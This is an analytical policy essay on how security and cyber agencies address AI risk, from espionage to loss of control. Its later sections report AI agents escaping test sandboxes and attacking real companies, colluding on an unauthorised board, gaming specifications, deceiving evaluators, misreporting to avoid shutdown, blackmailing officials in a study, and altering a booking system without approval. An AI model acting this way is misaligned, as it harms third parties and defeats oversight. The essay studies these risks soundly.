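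A shortage of targets seems a more important reason for the lack of cases. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so spies seeking the best models have little reason to target the Netherlands or Norway. This explanation fits Britain less well, because Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. MI5 should therefore have more to report than its Dutch or Norwegian counterparts, but it doesn't publish an annual report, so the absence of such a case is less noticeable.

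The threat is also probably less specific to AI than the services' wording suggests. The competitions and job advertisements can be used to collect whatever turns out to be useful, and officials usually mention AI in a list with quantum computing and biotechnology. An AI start-up in Montreal may be in danger mainly because it is a technology start-up.

The last two explanations fit the evidence best. If the shortage of targets is the reason, named cases should appear in allied countries as their companies build more capable models. If the threat is general, AI should remain a modest share of technology espionage even then. Counts of cases by technology would help show which is right. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to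 Deterrence*. The list would produce named cases of distillation but omit thefts by hackers or insiders unless Congress widened it.

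## Dedicated studies and statements on frontier AI and loss of control

Most annual reports and outlooks leave out loss of control, in which an AI system does damage with nobody directing it. Some allied agencies have discussed it elsewhere. Three Dutch services considered it in a 2024 study and thought it very unlikely to affect national security. The head of MI5 raised it as a future risk in 2025, and in May 2026 cyber agencies from all the Five Eyes countries advised organisations on AI agents that misbehave. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

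### The Dutch study of 2024

In December 2024 the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), which examines how AI affects six Dutch national interests. The NCTV is the government's coordinator for counterterrorism and security.

The Dutch government has a method for assessing threats to these interests. For physical safety, for example, analysts consider deaths, serious injuries and shortages of basic necessities. The three services borrowed the list of interests but did not rate the threat to any of them, and they write in an annex that they do not determine how great a threat AI is. Their study therefore gives no basis for arguing that AI endangers Dutch democracy more than the Dutch economy.

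| National interest | Main finding | Does the harm need an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial security, including computer networks | Armies and hackers that use AI already add to existing threats | Yes |
| Physical safety | No substantial threat yet; possible later dangers include sabotaged self-driving cars and biological weapons | Yes |
| Economic security | Dependence on foreign suppliers of AI could give them power over the government | Usually |
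| Ecological security | Nobody uses AI to damage nature on purpose; the effect of its power and water use is hard to measure | No |
| Social and political stability | Disinformation, extremist propaganda and biased decisions | Not for biased decisions |
| International legal order | Competition over AI could shift power between states | Yes, in the form of rival states |

The services' main conclusion is that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands, but they were cautious about how much it already had. They wrote that its influence on cyberattacks was not clearly visible, whereas the AIVD says in its report for 2025 that AI is considerably speeding up the development of attack tools. They also doubted that AI propaganda leads more people to radicalise, because what moves someone to act probably varies a lot from person to person. In the study's most concrete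 case, from July 2024, the AIVD, the MIVD and the Dutch police helped to disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X.

The three Dutch services start from the premise that AI is not a danger in itself, and that the threat lies in how people use it and what they intend. That premise fits a hacker who writes malware with a chatbot, but not the services' own warning that careless use of AI could unintentionally harm national security, with consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes. If a faulty AI system shuts down a power grid, nobody's intentions explain it. The services therefore go beyond misuse, although they give unintentional harm only a paragraph.

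The services discussed loss of control separately, at the end. They wrote that AI capable of gaining control over people was not a threat to national security at the time, and that the chance of it ever affecting national security was "very small" (*zeer gering*). They thought AI systems would become harder to control if they could survive without human help, copy themselves and modify themselves. No system could do this in 2024, but the services did not rule it out for the future, and they mentioned research in which advanced models had managed some of the relevant tasks.

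The words "at some point" make this a very strong forecast. If they include the 2040s, the services needed good reasons for their confidence, and the main one they give is that the idea is controversial. They are even surer in their introduction, where they write that AI will "certainly not" mean the end of humanity. Yet they also write that AI will take decades to mature and that its effects on society are partly unpredictable, which makes it hard to be certain about the outcome. They may have meant only that they saw little risk in the next few years, which would have been much easier to defend in 2024.

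The Dutch services give a single probability for two kinds of loss of control. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, calls these passive and active. Loss of control is passive when people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it too much. It is active when the system itself undermines their control, for instance by hiding what it can do. The Dutch services mention both people leaving more and more important decisions to AI and AI systems trying to extend their own influence. They should have judged these separately, because they expect AI to be used in more and more of the economy, which makes passive loss of control more likely.

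Their estimate was probably low partly because they expected little of AI in general. They wrote that most experts doubted AI would ever match the full breadth of human intelligence, and they questioned whether language models could have original ideas. Models have improved enormously since then, so the estimate needs redoing even if it was right at the time.

Clingendael, a Dutch research institute for international relations, took a different approach to the same six interests in 2025. Its researchers interviewed experts about current AI, held a workshop in May and wrote three scenarios called "Plausible Tomorrows". They asked how AI might strengthen the six interests as well as threaten them, and how Dutch and EU policymakers should respond.

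Scenarios suit serious but unlikely events because an author can work out what would happen without first deciding how likely it is. A ministry could use a scenario to ask who would switch off a failing AI system at a port, a question it may never ask if it reads only that the likelihood of such a failure is "very small". However, a vivid scenario can make an event seem more probable than it is.

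Clingendael also starts from the rivalry between states, much more than from the behaviour of AI. Its introduction describes Europe's dependence on American models and suggests that a shift to open-source models could reduce it. For someone worried about loss of control, this shift has a drawback, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.

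### MI5 on autonomous AI

McCallum raised loss of control near the end of his October 2025 speech, after describing how terrorists and states misuse AI and how MI5 uses it to spot a gun in a collection of images or a phrase about an assassination plot in a mass of messages. He said MI5 also needed to "scope out" potential future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that AI might never "mean" us harm but could still cause it.

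This is clearly a statement about AI as a hazard, because the harm McCallum had in mind doesn't require anyone to intend it. It is also a general warning about the future, and he gave no example or probability. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, and that he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios.

He said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, to be thinking deeply about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. The Independent (2025) fairly reported that British spies had begun work on tackling the risk of rogue AI, but he described no work beyond this thinking and mentioned no team, budget or deadline.

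Despite the disclaimer about films, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a self-aware AI tries to wipe out humanity. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted the passage by the head of MI5 in a question for debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Researchers had warned about loss of control for years, but the MI5 passage was an official statement that a politician could cite.

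McCallum returned to the subject in October 2026. According to Reuters, he discussed terrorists and biological weapons, then said that AI also presented a risk in itself. This is almost the opposite of the Dutch services' premise. AI agents had been breaking into companies' systems since July, so by then he could point to real incidents.

The new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which Khanna abbreviates to AITAC, could study both this danger and terrorists' use of chatbots, but it would need different staff for each. An officer who has spent ten years on Islamist networks can judge whether a suspect's questions to a chatbot are alarming, but probably not whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers.

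Anne Keast-Butler, the director of Britain's GCHQ, called AI "an unstoppable force" in a lecture in May 2026, according to AP's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* (2026). Taken alone, the phrase is not a claim about loss of control, because a technology can be unstoppable simply because everybody wants it, even if people can still switch off every system that uses it.

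### Insecure agents and misbehaving agents

An AI agent can do damage because somebody has tricked it, which is the kind of security weakness that cyber agencies have dealt with for decades. It can also do damage by carrying out its task in a way its owner never wanted, which is closer to what McCallum was worried about.

Both appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber agencies. The page of the same title from New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, gives the publication date as 1 May 2026, two months before the break-ins.

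In one of the agencies' examples of a security weakness, a company uses an AI agent to approve purchases. The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

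An AI agent can misbehave without an attacker's involvement. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates, because installing them requires a restart. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, meaning that the agent achieves the goal as its owner wrote it but defeats the purpose. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that some AI systems have shown that they can strategically deceive people. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a software flaw that it should have reported.

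| What happens | Who wants the harm? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email make an agent download malware | An attacker | Checking inputs; narrow permissions |
| An agent disables updates to avoid restarts | Nobody | Clearer goals; human approval; narrow permissions |
| An agent misreports what it has done | Nobody outside the system | Independent monitoring that compares its reports with the records |

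Narrow permissions limit the damage in the first two cases, so a company doesn't always need to know which problem it has. But checking emails for hidden instructions won't stop an agent that misbehaves without them. Asking the agent what went wrong is reasonable after an ordinary software error, but much less reliable if the agent may be giving false answers.

The agencies are still more comfortable discussing human adversaries than agents that misbehave on their own. They open their section on agents' behaviour with an example in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This is a good warning about permissions, but the malicious intent comes from the person, and the agent only follows instructions.

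They also do not name a case of strategic deception. The House of Lords Library describes one relevant study, in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in an imaginary company and put them under pressure. Some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed commands. The study is good evidence that models can do such things, but weak evidence about how often they would in an ordinary office, because the researchers built the situation to test the models' limits.

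The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They say a person should approve any action with serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until testing improves, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. However, the agencies note at the start of the guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Few tasks in those sectors are low-risk, so many of the organisations that most need the advice were evidently already using agents for riskier tasks when the guidance was published.

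### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

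METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. *AI Alignment*, an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives a slightly different account, saying the agents inferred that another company might have the solutions. CSIRO calls the incident an extreme example of specification gaming. Either account fits that description, because taking the solutions or the scoring method would defeat the purpose of the test.

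Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

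The agents departed from their instructions to different degrees. Claude's task was to hack, and it hacked the wrong targets after receiving false information about where it was. A human tester might have made the same mistake at first, though a careful one would have stopped when the evidence changed. OpenAI's agents had no permission to talk to one another or to attack Hugging Face. Poor security contributed in both cases, since a properly isolated test environment would have contained the agents. But it doesn't explain why they attacked a real company once they were out.

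None of this is loss of control in the full sense, in which people can no longer stop a system, so the break-ins don't refute the Dutch services' estimate about AI gaining control over people. They are much stronger evidence against the premise that a threat requires somebody with harmful intentions, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it.

### What the agencies published afterwards

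The Norwegian, Dutch, German and Canadian reports of 2026 and Burgess's speech of 24 June all predate these disclosures, so the absence of any mention of agents that break into systems unprompted does not show how seriously the services take the danger now.

The Australian Signals Directorate was the quickest to publish advice. On 24 July, it referred organisations to the joint guidance and recommended ways to monitor agents and interrupt or halt them if necessary (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Its next notice, on 11 August, described a real case. An Australian had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency attributed the incident to goal misalignment and specification gaming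 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The harm was trivial, but the incident is the kind of evidence that the annual reports lack. It has a date, a victim and an action that nobody had asked for, and no adversary was involved. It also combined both kinds of problem. The booking system had a weakness, and ASD advised companies that run online services to look for such flaws, because agents might find and exploit them quickly. A customer who used to put up with a clumsy website may now send an agent that looks for a way around the rules.

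Two months later, ASD acknowledged in its annual report that AI had not introduced new cyber threats. That is defensible if it means that intruders still use familiar methods, but less so if it also covers who the intruders are, because a gym's security plan is unlikely to have treated a well-meaning customer's software as a threat.

Blaise Metreweli, chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, went further on 5 December, warning at the Doha Forum, a conference in Qatar, of "catastrophic risks" from AI, including a threat to human control, according to AFP's *Could AI escape human control?*. She also called for crisis hotlines with China and asked American and Chinese AI companies to let outsiders test new models before releasing them to the public (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

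The hotline makes more sense for accidents than for most kinds of misuse. If agents from a laboratory in Shanghai escaped from a test and attacked a British bank, British officials would see a large, fast attack from China and might reasonably conclude that Beijing had ordered it. A call could prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials knew what had happened and British officials believed them, and both conditions would be hard to meet. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit organisation, has made the more ambitious proposal that countries develop matching off switches to shut down escaped systems quickly.

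Metreweli's warning covered more than loss of control. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), citing Sky News, reported that MI6 and its partners are monitoring risks from chemical and biological weapons, autonomous weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. These risks would mostly come from states or terrorist groups, which intelligence services have long experience of watching.

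The agencies that have discussed AI risks other than misuse since July are mainly British and Australian. The next Norwegian, Canadian and Dutch reports should appear in the first months of 2027. If they still discuss only adversaries, the omission will be more informative than it was in 2026. PST could justify the omission because it defines a threat as an intention, but it could instead follow the Danish military service, which assesses accidental damage to sea cables.

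### Whose task this is

The best argument for involving security services is that they could help identify the cause of an incident in its first hours. A company under attack from hundreds of AI agents can't easily tell whether a foreign state, a criminal or a failed experiment is responsible. Security services and cyber agencies already deal with that kind of uncertainty and can check whether known hacking groups are active. If they treated runaway AI as outside their remit, they would be slower to consider it and might wrongly blame a foreign state such as Russia for an accident.

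Intelligence services can also learn things that developers won't volunteer. A government institute usually tests the models that companies give it. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model for two days and kept it secret, an intelligence service would have a better chance than an institute of finding out.

However, the services' usual methods, such as informants and intercepted calls, can reveal what people intend but not whether a model will disable its own monitoring. That requires experiments on the model, which the AI Security Institute already runs. One of its teams designs and tests ways to stop AI systems undermining human control, for example by having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. Another funds research into training models to do what people want. In December 2025 the institute reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to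 evade human control were improving. This is more informative than McCallum's "may" because it comes from testing. British government testers also reported a break-in of their own in 2026, separate from Anthropic's four.

Security services' secrecy is another reason to give most of the work to others. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, so any developer could check whether its own test environment had the same weaknesses. A security service might have investigated just as well but classified the result. Classification protects sources when the subject is a spy ring, but a model has no accomplices who could be tipped off, and the people who most need the details are engineers at other companies.

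A spy agency or testing institute can't necessarily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Britain had no AI-specific legislation at the start of 2026, and the government was still planning to give the institute a basis in law, so Metreweli could only ask developers to accept testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants legislation to make such tests compulsory for general-purpose models and to let regulators intervene when a model poses serious risks. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, when asked about rogue AI, told MPs "I cannot assure the committee". If a developer can't give that assurance, it shouldn't decide alone whether to release a model anyway, and it would be strange to leave that decision to spy agencies.

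In joint guidance, the Five Eyes cyber agencies recommend that organisations handle AI security as part of ordinary cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. This is sensible for a hospital, which already has people who manage permissions and read logs and is unlikely to hire an expert on deceptive models. But the agencies also write that rules made for human staff don't always work for AI agents, and that gaps in current tests can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The hospital's network team can restrict what an agent may do, but it can't find out whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, so it depends on the developer or a public institute to have checked.

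Dividing the work by stage would answer most of these objections. Institutes and regulators would examine models before release, and cyber agencies would help victims once an agent had reached somebody else's network. Security services would look for an adversary and hand the case over if they found none. The weak point is the handover from a developer that notices an escape to the officials who have to warn possible victims. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this for the British government in 2025. It recommended a shared definition of loss of control and clear procedures for raising the alarm, and said governments should consider requiring developers to report incidents.

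Compulsory reporting would help the agencies most. ASD acted quickly in publishing its notice about the gym the day after ABC News broke the story. But if an escaped agent were moving through a power company's systems, officials would need to hear from the developer within minutes, before any journalist did.
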